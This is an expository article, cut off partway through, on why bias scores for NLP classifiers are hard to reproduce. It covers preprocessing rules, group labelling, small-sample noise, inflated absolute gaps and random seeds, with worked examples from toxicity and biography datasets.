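# Reproducible bias measurement in natural language processing: preprocessing, batches and random seeds

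## What goes into a bias score and why it is easy to disturb

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that works with human language. It covers translation, search, text classification and, since the arrival of large language models, conversation. NLP systems often serve some social groups worse than others, or handle text about one group differently from text about another. A bias score is any number meant to express such a difference. Researchers have published bias scores for word representations, classifiers and now chat models, and developers consult them when deciding whether a model needs fixing.

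A bias score is reproducible if other people can obtain it again from the published description, code or data. This is difficult because the score depends on many small decisions about how to clean the text, how to feed it to the model and which random seeds to use, and papers often mention only a few of them. Much of the evidence on how much these decisions matter comes from small classifiers tested before 2025. Auditors of large language models have since encountered another form of this problem, because these models can give different answers to the same prompt.

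### From raw comments to a published gap

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a classifier to flag toxic comments, using 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not, with "toxic" meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of the discussion. Early versions of the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" because of the training data, in which "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

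Turning that observation into a number takes a series of choices, starting before any model exists with which comments to collect. Toxic comments are rare, making up no more than 3% of Twitter posts according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), so people who build datasets seldom sample purely at random. Many search for abusive keywords or heated topics, and the words they search for can then appear in toxic comments more often than they would in ordinary conversation.

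Researchers also have to decide how to turn raters' answers into labels. For a later dataset of 1.8 million comments, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, let raters choose from "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". A classifier with two outputs needs two labels, so researchers must either assign the "Hard to Say" answers to one of them or drop those answers.

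The next step is to assign comments to groups. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) says that a classifier should not remove safe comments from one group of users more often than from another. Dixon and colleagues had no information about who wrote the comments, so they compared comments that *mention* different groups. A program can find these mentions by searching for a list of identity words, or human raters can read each comment and say whom it refers to. Borkan and colleagues used human raters for 450,000 comments, and the raters could catch phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a word list would miss. Two teams with the same comments can therefore end up with different groups. Filtering, cleaning, merging labels and assigning groups are all part of preprocessing, which means everything done to data before they are given to a model.

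Training adds random choices. The model processes the examples in mini-batches, small sets that it handles together in one step, and after each step the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. A random number generator shuffles the examples into a sequence, called the data order, and usually also sets the model's starting values. The random seed is the number that starts this generator and determines its output. A run is one complete training or measurement. Two training runs with different seeds produce different models, which may be equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different comments. Dixon and colleagues trained each of their models ten times for this reason.

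The finished model gives each comment a score, and researchers must choose a threshold above which comments are flagged. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which false alarms and misses are equally frequent on a general test set, and they recomputed it for every model. Borkan and colleagues warn that the choice of threshold can change results drastically, and they built measures that compare whole distributions of scores instead.

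With a threshold fixed, the rest is counting. For each group, let FP be the number of harmless comments that the classifier flags and TN the number that it correctly leaves alone. Let TP be the number of toxic comments that it flags and FN the number that it misses. Then:

False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

True positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

The false positive rate is thus the share of truly harmless comments that the system wrongly flags. A group gap is the difference between two groups in a rate of this kind:

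Group gap: FPR(A) − FPR(B)

The equalized odds difference combines two gaps, ignoring their signs and keeping the larger:

Equalized odds difference = max( |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| , |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| )

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 26 of 200 harmless comments about group A and 200 of 2,000 about group B. The false positive rates are 13% and 10%, a gap of 3 percentage points. Suppose it also catches 75% of the toxic comments about A and 80% of those about B. The equalized odds difference is then 5 percentage points.

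The score is 4 points instead of 5 if it is the mean of the two gaps rather than the larger one. Fairlearn, a widely used open-source library for computing such scores, has a setting that switches between the two under the same function name. It also offers a ratio version, which divides the smaller rate by the larger and keeps the lower of the two results. Here the ratio is 0.77 and comes from the false positives, whereas the 5-point gap came from the true positives. The choice between a difference and a ratio can therefore change which of the classifier's faults the score reflects, even when the predictions are the same.

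More than two groups call for one more decision. Fairlearn subtracts the smallest rate from the largest. Dixon and colleagues, who had about fifty identity terms, added up the distance of each term's false positive rate from the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|, summed over all terms t

The published scores are 74.13 for the original model and 52.94 after training with 4,620 additional harmless passages chosen to balance the identity terms. A control model given the same number of randomly chosen passages scored 77.72. No single model can score 74 with this formula, because it adds up only fifty or so differences, each at most 1. The published scores are presumably sums over all ten training runs, although the printed formula doesn't include that sum. If so, a reader who recomputed the score from one model would get about a tenth of the published figure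 and have no way of knowing why.

### Scores that do not use error rates

Two other kinds of bias score are word-association tests and flip rates. Word-association tests examine word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, in which words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The tester picks seed words (unrelated to random seeds), for instance "man, he, boy" and "woman, she, girl", and measures whether a word such as "manager" lies closer to one list than to the other. The best-known of these tests, the Word Embedding Association Test, compares words with lists of pleasant and unpleasant terms. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, report that it sometimes gives contradictory results for word lists of similar meaning. Flip rates are used in newer work on language models. The auditor writes a prompt, changes only the group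 it names, and checks whether the answer changes. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, define the flip rate as the fraction of cases in which it does. Similarly, Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, described the same patient to models under eight combinations of race and sex. They note that auditors rarely compare a flip rate with its noise floor, the rate at which answers change when the prompt stays the same.

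### Why a gap is less stable than accuracy

A test set is a sample, and a different sample of comments would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error measures the typical size of that accident. For a true rate p measured on n independent comments it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A classifier that treats two groups identically, with a false positive rate of 10% for each, might be tested on 200 harmless comments from one group and 2,000 from the other. These sizes are realistic. Borkan and colleagues' table of identity mentions lists 2,499 comments about transgender people, 21% of them toxic. A team that set aside a tenth of the data for testing would have just under 200 harmless comments in that group's test set.

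| Quantity | True value | Comments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, smaller group | 10% | 200 | 2.1 points |
| False positive rate, larger group | 10% | 2,000 | 0.7 points |
| Gap between the groups | 0 | 200 and 2,000 | 2.2 points |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 10,000 | 0.3 points |

The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors, so nearly all of it comes from the smaller group. Collecting more comments about the larger group would barely reduce it. The gap is about seven times as uncertain as the accuracy, even though both come from the same model.

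The small denominator matters even when someone repeats the measurement on the *same* test set, where the sample is fixed. If the smaller group has 200 harmless comments and the test set has 10,000 comments, one more false positive in that group raises its false positive rate by half a point but lowers accuracy by only a hundredth of a point. If a new cleaning rule or random seed pushes ten of those harmless comments over the threshold, the gap moves by 5 points and accuracy by 0.1, so a developer who watches only accuracy will miss the change.

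*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) reports this kind of instability for occupation classifiers. With samples of 10,000 or 20,000 observations, the gender gap in the true positive rate for surgeons was negative in most samples but positive in some. The smallest samples left only 41 predicted surgeons in the test set. The experiment does not separate two effects of having fewer observations, a less stable score and a less stable model. Still, anyone who drew only one sample could have reported the opposite bias.

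The problem is worse in very small groups. With five harmless comments, the false positive rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. With none, the rate is undefined because the formula divides by zero, so the evaluator has to decide whether to drop the group, enter a zero or merge it with another. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that handling such undefined cases carelessly can mislead an evaluation.

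Balanced artificial test sets solve this problem only in part. Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything". This gives roughly 770 harmless sentences per term. But the sentences share a limited stock of templates, so they are far from independent, and the formula above would overstate the certainty of the result. They are also easier than real text. When Borkan and colleagues tested the same two toxicity models on both kinds of data, the models showed more bias and more variation between groups on the real comments.

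There is a further problem, which does not average out. Many papers report the gap without its sign, as the equalized odds difference does by definition. In the example the signed gap scatters around zero with a standard error of 2.2 points, and half of the accidents favour one group and half the other. Removing the sign turns all of them into apparent bias. For a bell-shaped distribution around zero, the average absolute value is the standard error times √(2/π), or about 0.8, so

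average absolute gap ≈ 0.8 × 2.2 ≈ 1.8 points

for a classifier that treats the groups exactly alike. The excess shrinks as the real difference grows: a true gap of 2 points averages about 2.4 when measured this way, and a true gap of 5 stays close to 5. The distortion is therefore worst where the classifier is nearly fair, which is where a successful repair is supposed to leave it.

The equalized odds difference is the larger of two absolute gaps, which inflates it further. If the test set also includes 50 toxic comments from the smaller group and 500 from the larger, and the underlying true positive rate is 80% for both, the equalized odds difference averages about 5 points, even though the model again treats both groups the same.

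Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, gave a general argument for why noise inflates bias scores. The absolute value is a convex function, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a convex function of a noisy quantity is at least as large as the function of its average. They simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups and tried six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the largest rate minus the smallest, all of which came out too high. With evenly sized groups, the excess grew with the number of groups, so a model can appear more biased by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands.

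For one summary, the variance between groups, they could calculate the excess exactly. It equals the average squared standard error of the groups and can be subtracted. With two groups, this amounts to squaring the gap and subtracting both squared standard errors. In the earlier example, with rates of 13% and 10%, the squared gap is 9 and the squared standard errors add up to about 6.1. That leaves 2.9, or a gap of about 1.7 points instead of 3. With the same standard errors, an observed gap of 2 points would be corrected to zero, because its square is less than 6.1.

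Putting an interval around the score, the usual remedy, does not fix this by itself. To bootstrap an interval, the analyst repeatedly draws comments from the test set, with replacement, and recomputes the score each time. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance across groups, and none of 1,000 uncorrected bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero. Redrawing adds noise to what is already in the score, and once they subtracted both, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero. On a real model, which predicted income from census records and involved no text, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rate by race and by age, while the corrected intervals included zero.

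Gaps in small groups may still be real. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing every gap with one fixed limit leads to false alarms in small groups and missed differences in large ones. Ferrara proposes asking what the smallest detectable disparity is for a group of a given size. With 200 harmless comments in one group, 2,000 in the other and a base rate of 10%, the true gap must be between 6 and 7 percentage points for a test at the 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a classifier wrongly flagged 15% of the smaller group's harmless comments and 10% of the larger group's, the test would miss the gap about half the time.

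### Reproducing a value, a finding or a conclusion

Whether such a score "reproduces" depends on what the word means, and definitions have long conflicted. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) found six incompatible ones, and the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer science, once swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". *Three Dimensions of Reproducibility in Natural Language Processing* (Cohen, Xia and colleagues, 2018) proposed a scheme that is more useful here, and *Responsible Replicable Research* (Mieskes, 2025) still teaches it. The scheme separates three things that a second team might obtain again.

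A value is a number, such as the gap of 3 points. A finding is a relationship between values, for example that the classifier flags harmless comments about group A more often than those about group B, or that a repaired model has a smaller gap than the original. A conclusion is a broad statement that someone infers from findings, such as that balancing the training data makes toxicity classifiers fairer. Two teams can agree on every finding and still draw different conclusions.

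Repeating an experiment seldom gives exactly the same score, even when the score is more stable than a gap between groups. Belz and colleagues collected 513 results from across NLP that researchers had tried to reproduce under the same conditions. Only 77 of the new scores (15%) were identical to the originals, and about a quarter of the differences exceeded 5% of the original score. When a gap of 3 points is measured on 200 comments, a single changed decision changes the gap by 17%. Two papers by Cohen and colleagues reported the frequency of negation in the same collection of texts, and their figures differed by roughly a factor of two.

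A finding, such as which group has the higher false positive rate, can hold even when the exact value changes, but it can also reverse when the groups are small. If the true false positive rates of two groups are 13% and 10%, a new test set of the same size will show the second group with the higher rate about one time in nine.

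## Recording the preprocessing rules

Many preprocessing rules add, drop or relabel texts, and a few dozen such changes can greatly change the gap for a small group. Researchers often run one script over all their data, which changes both the model, through the training set, and the measurement, through the test set. To separate the two effects, researchers can keep a trained model fixed, reprocess only the test set and compute the gap again.

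It is hard to find experiments that change one cleaning rule and then measure a gap between groups in text. For several steps, it is clear how the rule can change the gap, but there is little evidence about how large the change typically is.

### Which texts remain

A dataset's name doesn't identify exactly which texts a team used. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short online biographies, each with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations, to test whether classifiers recognise men and women in the same job equally well. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* used a dataset with the same name and origin but 388,862 biographies, 2.1% fewer.

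A loss of 2% hardly matters if it is random, but losses from social media are unlikely to be. Many tweet collections are shared as lists of identification numbers, so each new team has to download the tweets itself, and by then the users or the platform may have deleted some. If the platform's own filter resembles the classifier under test, many of the missing tweets will be ones the classifier would have flagged. The earlier classifier wrongly flags 26 of 200 harmless comments about group A, or 13%, against 10% for group B. If 20 of the 200 disappear, including ten of the 26, the rate for A drops to 16 in 180, or 8.9%, and group B appears to be treated worse. A team should therefore record the dataset version, the download date, and how many texts it expected and obtained for each group and label. It can also publish a checksum, a short code that a program computes from the file, so that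 others can check they have the same file.

Filtering removes texts on purpose. For example, De-Arteaga and colleagues kept only lines that began with what looked like a name, followed by "is a" and an occupation. They inferred gender from the pronouns, and they acknowledge that this binary scheme erases people who do not fit it. Bias scores from the dataset therefore cannot cover those people.

Even when texts about every group remain after filtering, the mix of texts about each group changes. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the large language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. After the researchers controlled for differences in wording, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Gaps in missed hate speech mostly remained after the same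 control. False positives for gay people were concentrated in reclaimed slurs and words with a second, unrelated meaning, so a filter that dropped every comment with a slur would probably hide many of these errors. *Thesis Distillation* (2023), which examined earlier hate speech classifiers, also found that fairness scores depended on the evaluation dataset. It recommends test sets in which the groups appear in similar contexts and have similar shares of hateful examples.

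The best counts of what researchers filter out come from tabular data, meaning tables of attributes such as age and income. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined how 142 publications used 36 tabular datasets. One was COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants in Florida and has six categories for race. Of the 69 publications that used it, 59 gave enough detail to reconstruct how they had handled race, and those 59 handled it in eight different ways. Thirty-eight discarded some of the groups, twenty merged groups, and one kept all six. Fifty-three ended up with only two groups. The 58 publications that discarded or merged groups could not have found a gap specific to Asian or Native American defendants.

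Preprocessing also often removes people with missing entries. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) studied this in Adult, a table of US census records used to predict income, in which 2,399 of 32,561 people have at least one missing entry. Country of origin was missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. Only 14% of the people with incomplete records had high incomes, compared with 24% of the rest, so deleting them changes both the mix of groups and the share of people with high incomes, the outcome the model has to predict.

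Yet in 530 runs, disparate impact (the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable predictions) did not differ significantly between deleting these people and filling in their missing entries. The experiment therefore gives little support to the abstract's claim that the choice of cleaning method can affect how well mitigation methods work. But it doesn't rule out an effect on error rates, because disparate impact doesn't measure whether predictions are correct, and only 7% of the records were incomplete. For each filter, researchers should record the exact condition and the number of items removed from each group under each label.

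Duplicates distort a measured gap between groups in two ways. If the same harmless comment appears eleven times in the test set and the classifier flags it, one mistake counts as eleven. If some copies are in the training data and others in the test data, the classifier is tested on examples it was trained on, and it will score better on whichever group has more copies. De-Arteaga and colleagues treated two biographies as duplicates if the first name, last name and occupation matched and the middle names did not conflict. This rule catches rewritten biographies of the same person, but it also merges two different nurses who share a name, and it would remove more people from communities in which a few surnames are very common. The order of steps also matters, because two tweets that differ only in their links become identical once a cleaning program replaces every link with the same word.

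### Changing the words

Lowercasing turns "Black" into "black" and "US" into "us". If a program searches for identity words after this step, it will count comments about black coffee as comments about Black people. The classifier probably flags few of the coffee comments, so including them lowers the group's false positive rate. Some models, such as the "uncased" version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, lowercase text as it enters the model. A reader who checks only the team's cleaning code will miss this step, so the record needs to include the model's exact name as well as the cleaning rules.

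Preprocessing social media text requires rules for user names, links and hashtags. *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* (2024) gives rules that others can follow: it replaces each link with "URL" and each user name with "MENTION", deletes tags such as "rt", expands contractions and then removes punctuation. One stated purpose of hiding user names was to avoid bias against individuals.

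There is some evidence that marks such as "@" and "!" affect predictions. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) looked for the causes of racial bias in a hate speech classifier, since earlier work had found that such systems give higher toxicity scores to posts in African American English. The tokens with the most influence on the misclassified tweets included "@" and "!", along with "white" and "trash". Masking a random token changed the predicted label 1.8% of the time, and masking the influential tokens changed it far more often. Changed labels don't necessarily mean a different gap between groups, but a team that strips "@" and "!" removes signals that the classifier used when it made these mistakes.

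Hashtags also affect group membership. A program that searches for whole words won't find "Muslim" in "#MuslimBan" unless an earlier step splits the hashtag, and deleting hashtags removes the mention entirely. The simplest way to record such rules is to publish the search patterns in the order the program applies them. The team should also record what the annotators saw. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes a tweet with a doubtful label and a link that the annotators could follow but the classifier could not.

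Many cleaning scripts also delete stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) tested three popular stopword lists on classifiers of legal texts, and all three gave worse overall performance than no removal in every test. Common stopword lists also include "he", "she", "his" and "her". Some researchers delete exactly these words to mitigate gender bias, so routine stopword removal may also act as mitigation and alter the measured gender gap.

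### Biographies without gender words

Researchers have studied this kind of deletion most closely in the biographies dataset. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the first sentence of each biography, which names the occupation, and trained three kinds of classifier to predict the occupation from the rest. The simplest used only the set of words that occur in a biography. With all words present, it recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 points.

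They then deleted the person's first name and eleven words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". If the program ignores capital letters, deleting "ms" also removes "MS", the abbreviation for a master's degree. The gaps shrank and accuracy stayed roughly the same, but large gaps remained in some occupations. The classifiers still did worse on women in occupations with few women. For the simplest classifier, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gap fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

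A neural network could still infer the person's gender from 68.2% of the cleaned biographies in a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time. The occupation classifier also gave more weight to words such as "women" once the pronouns were gone. Jourdan (2024) reports in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, a doctoral thesis on fairness in NLP, that a larger language model guessed gender with over 90% accuracy after the same kind of removal.

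*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* later used a different version of this step on the same biographies. Its classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that is sensitive to sentence structure, so the researchers replaced words where De-Arteaga and colleagues had deleted them. They renamed everyone Camille, added "miss" to the word list, and changed the pronouns and titles in all the biographies to those of one gender. They trained 50 models at each of four sample sizes, up to 120,000 biographies.

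The effect of the replacement depended on the bias score. The first score compares the share of real members of an occupation whom the model recognised for each gender. On this score, men's advantage among surgeons shrank and women's advantage among physicians grew, so both changes favoured women. A second score, predictive parity, compares how often a prediction such as "surgeon" is correct for each gender. On this score, men's advantage among surgeons grew and women's advantage among physicians shrank, so both changes favoured men.

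This happened because the models now assigned more women to both occupations. They identified more of the female surgeons, but a smaller share of the women they labelled as surgeons were surgeons. The two scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of the 25 occupations that had enough predictions to compare. Depending on the score they used, someone could truthfully report that removing gender words had reduced the bias against female surgeons or that it had increased it.

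Removing names and pronouns also affects how much other mitigation methods seem to achieve. *What's in a Name?* (2019) tested its methods on both the original biographies and a version without names and pronouns. On the original version, one method reduced the typical gender gap in true positive rates from 0.173 to 0.165. The reductions on the cleaned version were even smaller, probably because the cleaning had left less gender information to remove. Readers can't compare a paper's result with others unless they know which version it used.

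*Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) masked the names of targeted communities in the training data. Measured bias fell and accuracy rose slightly, but the paper notes that masking also loses information. A team that removes or masks words should publish the full list of those words and say whether it changed the test texts as well as the training texts.

### Tokens and length limits

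A language model reads tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Byte-pair encoding, a common way of producing them, keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. *Tokenization Matters* (2023) is one of the few papers that directly test how this affects a bias score. It studies neopronouns such as "xe" and "ey", which some non-binary people use and which language models often get wrong. Standard tokenization splits these words but keeps "he" and "she" whole. The researchers kept neopronouns whole too, then trained GPT-based models further on suitable text. The models used the right pronoun consistently up to 58.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% after the same kind of training with standard tokenization. Two ordinary tokenizers would probably differ by less, because 58.4% is the best result and the tokenization was changed specifically to fix this problem.

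The most detailed evidence on undocumented text cleaning comes from outside bias research. In *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) tried to reproduce results for four automatic measures of the quality of translations and other generated text. These measures use BERT to compare a system's output with a human reference or with the source text, and researchers judge them by how well they correlate with human ratings. Three of the four had reproducibility problems. For one of them, MoverScore, five of seven correlations on a translation benchmark matched the published values exactly, and the other two were lower by roughly 0.01 and 0.03. MoverScore's creators explained privately that they had changed the preprocessing for the languages in those two results, a change that neither the paper nor the code documented.

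Chen and colleagues then varied the cleaning steps one at a time. Across four stopword settings (no removal, or removal with one of three lists), the correlation with human ratings typically varied by 2–4% of its average, and by over 10% for Russian in one dataset. Different ways of handling word pieces changed it by less than 2% for most languages but by more than 4% for Turkish and Russian, whose words take many different endings. Removing punctuation usually changed it by less than 1%. These results don't measure bias, but the effects were uneven across languages, and that unevenness would create or hide a gap in any comparison of how well a system serves speakers of different languages.

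Models also have a maximum text length. Jourdan cut biographies to 512 tokens, always at the end of a sentence. The longest biography in the original dataset had 194 tokens, so this rule probably removed almost nothing. Shorter limits can affect groups unequally. If a tokenizer produces 1.3 tokens per word for one dialect and 1.8 for another, because it splits unfamiliar spellings, a limit of 128 tokens keeps about 98 words of a comment in the first dialect and 71 in the second. The classifier will then miss more insults that come late in comments in the second dialect. A team should record the tokenizer and its version, the limit, which end of the text it cut, and the share of each group's texts that exceeded the limit.

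### Labels and group membership

Merging labels changes which comments count as harmless, and therefore the false positive rate. Zhou and colleagues started with tweets that annotators had labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. They discarded the spam and merged "hateful" with "abusive", which gave 32,000 toxic tweets and 54,000 non-toxic ones. If they had treated only hateful tweets as toxic, every flagged abusive tweet would have counted as a false positive. Counting doubtful answers as harmless can also change the rate. Suppose a classifier flags 13% of 200 harmless comments about group A. If 40 "Hard to Say" comments are added and the classifier flags half of those 40, the false positive rate rises to 19%. A table showing how many comments in each group moved from each original label to each final one would let readers check for these effects.

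The next rule assigns texts to groups. Zhou and colleagues found mentions of minority groups with 26 search patterns for neutral words such as "gay" and "Muslim". They listed possibly offensive words for minorities separately, including slurs and reclaimed terms such as "queer". Their basic classifier wrongly flagged 10.2% of the harmless tweets with neutral identity words and 85.7% of those with words from the second list. A team that put "queer" on the first list might report that a much higher share of harmless tweets mentioning gay people were wrongly flagged.

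The 85.7% is fragile because it depends on very few harmless tweets. The paper gives it as 85.71%, which is six sevenths. That fraction and the F1 score for the same tweets, which combines the share of toxic tweets the classifier caught with the share of its flags that were right, imply that only seven or fourteen of the 553 tweets were harmless. A different result on one of them would change the rate by at least 7 points.

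For dialect, the same researchers used a model that estimates the probability that a tweet is in African American English, white-aligned English or one of two other categories. In some experiments they used the probabilities directly, and in others they assigned each tweet to its most probable dialect. Under the second rule, a tweet with a 40% probability of being in African American English can be assigned to that dialect, whereas a team that required 80% would exclude it.

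When human annotators identify mentions of a group, someone must decide how many annotators have to agree. Suppose several annotators read each comment, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments in the background (the comments that do not mention the group).

| Annotators who must see a mention | Harmless comments about the group | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Gap to the background |
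|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | 200 | 30 | 15% | 10 points |
| At least one | 500 | 45 | 9% | 4 points |

The model and its predictions are the same in both rows. The looser rule adds 300 comments in which only a minority of annotators saw a mention. The classifier flagged 15 of these, or 5%, which is the background rate. It evidently reacts to obvious mentions of the group but not to less obvious ones. The result under the looser rule is an average over both kinds.

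If a paper measured its original model with the stricter rule and its repaired model with the looser one, it could report a 60% reduction in the gap even if the repair had done nothing. The looser rule measures a different quantity, so its smaller standard error for the group's rate, about 1.3 points instead of 2.5, is not by itself a reason to prefer it. Since both rows come from the same predictions, a team can publish both with almost no extra work. It should also state how many annotators read each comment, whether exactly half is enough, and what happens to comments that mention two groups.

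### Splitting the data

The last rule divides the texts into training, validation and test sets. De-Arteaga and colleagues put 65% of the biographies in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 25% in the test set, with the same mix of occupations in each. The gender gap also depends on the number of women in each occupation, which this split does not fix. The later experiments with DistilBERT did preserve the share of each gender within each occupation. But a sample of 10,000 biographies contained only 51 female surgeons, and with 30% of the data reserved for testing, about 15 of them would be in the test set. Classifying one of those women differently would change the true positive rate for female surgeons by between 6 and 7 percentage points.

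Steps that learn something from the data should come after the split. For example, if a team fills in missing ages with an average that includes people in the test set, information about those people leaks into training. Schelter and colleagues inspected the code of an earlier benchmark for mitigation methods and found that it handled missing values before splitting the data. The benchmark also chose each method's settings by their results on the test set, which makes a method look better than it would on new data. To make a split repeatable, a team can publish the IDs of the items in each part and list the steps that came before the split.

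### When several rules differ at once

Published papers rarely differ in just one rule. Simson and colleagues compared how nine publications used a single tabular dataset, Bank. The dataset describes telephone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell term deposits, and the task is to predict which clients signed up. The official source offers four versions, and the publications used two of them. Some compared clients by age, others by job or marital status, and those that used age divided it into two groups in three different ways. Altogether, the publications used seven different combinations of these choices.

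The researchers applied each combination in turn, trained the same 13 models, and ranked them once by F1 and once by equalized odds difference, averaging over ten train–test splits. They compared pairs of combinations using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the models come out in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.75 for F1 and 0.04 for equalized odds difference. In one run, the second-fairest model under one combination was the second-least fair under another.

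That result is a strong reason not to compare fairness rankings across papers, but careless preprocessing doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Part of it comes from measuring different gaps, since a model that treats age groups equally may still treat married and single clients differently. Noise in the scores would also push the correlation towards zero. The experiment doesn't show how much disagreement would remain if everyone studied age and differed only in the age cutoff they chose.

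Readers often can't find out which preprocessing rules a paper used. Simson and colleagues checked 262 prediction experiments, each a pairing of one publication with one dataset. In half of them, a reader would have to guess which features the model used or could not tell at all. For 16% there was too little information to identify the predicted outcome, and for 9% the protected attribute was unclear. Code for the analysis was available for only 39% of all 280 pairings. Writing the rules down lets other people find mistakes in them. For example, ten of 22 publications that used the German Credit dataset reported taking each person's sex from a column that does not contain that information.

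*FairPrep* was an early attempt to make such choices explicit in software. It supports four datasets, all tabular, and its experiments show that some instability does not come from data cleaning. In 1,344 runs on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people, tuning the models' settings often gave higher accuracy and less variable fairness scores than using the defaults. On Ricci, a set of 118 firefighters' promotion records, logistic regression often did worse than chance when the researchers left numerical features unscaled, though decision trees were unaffected. If a model has failed to learn the task, a gap between groups in its results is little evidence about the mitigation method under test, so the record should include scaling and tuning.

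*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader remedy called FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with a software package that prepares them. The package downloads each dataset from its original source, then cleans, groups and splits it according to written defaults that users can change. By default, for instance, it replaces a missing number with the median of its column. Users can export the data after any step, which helps two teams find where their results diverge.

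The researchers used the defaults to test seven mitigation methods and an unmodified baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attributes, with five seeds and splits for each. This produced 5,440 models, and no method was consistently the best. Because the preparation rules were the same throughout, differences between papers' cleaning scripts can't explain that result.

Some of the defaults are debatable. When a method needs exactly two groups, the package merges people into a majority and a minority, a practice that Simson, Fabris and Kern had criticised a year earlier. Users can at least see the rule and change it. The package would not solve the problem for text as it stands. By default, it keeps at most 200 distinct values in a text column and groups the rarer ones together, so nearly every comment in a column of online comments would end up in the same category.

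## Random seeds and the order of training batches

Two teams that apply the same preprocessing rules to the same texts still get different models if they use different random seeds. Changing only the seed often has little effect on a text classifier's overall accuracy but a large effect on its bias score. The most detailed evidence about the cause comes from studies of tabular data and photographs, so it may not fully apply to text.

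### What a seed controls

Training adjusts a network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The program usually draws their starting values at random, because units that started identical would all learn the same thing. Many text classifiers start instead from a pretrained language model, one already trained on a large body of general text. Developers then fine-tune this model, or train it a little further, on labelled examples. In that case, the seed sets only the starting weights of the last layers, which turn the model's internal representation of a text into a label.

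The seed also sets the data order. At each step the program takes a mini-batch of b examples and moves the weights w in the direction that reduces the average error on them:

new w = w − η × (1/b) × Σ ∇(error on example i)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. One pass through the training data is an epoch, and the program normally reshuffles the data before each one. Every order uses the same examples, but each step starts where the previous one ended, so different orders lead to different final weights.

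Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Some scripts use the same seed to split the data into training and test sets. A new seed then changes the test comments as well as the model, which adds the sampling error described earlier to any effect of training.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, kept the data split fixed and used separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order. They cite earlier work by Friedler and colleagues in which the split had a notable effect on fairness scores. If a paper reports only "seed 42", readers cannot tell which of these choices the seed controlled. Even two runs with the same seed can differ.

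### Toxic text: stable accuracy, unstable gaps

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned fourteen language models to recognise toxic text. The models ranged in size from 12 million weights to 400 million (DeBERTa-large). The researchers used Jigsaw, a dataset of comments on news articles, and HateXplain, a much smaller dataset of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. They measured bias as the equalized odds difference between texts that mention religion and texts that don't, and did the same for race and gender.

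The main measure of overall performance was balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on toxic texts and its accuracy on harmless texts. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading on Jigsaw, where a program that labeled every comment harmless would be right about 92% of the time.

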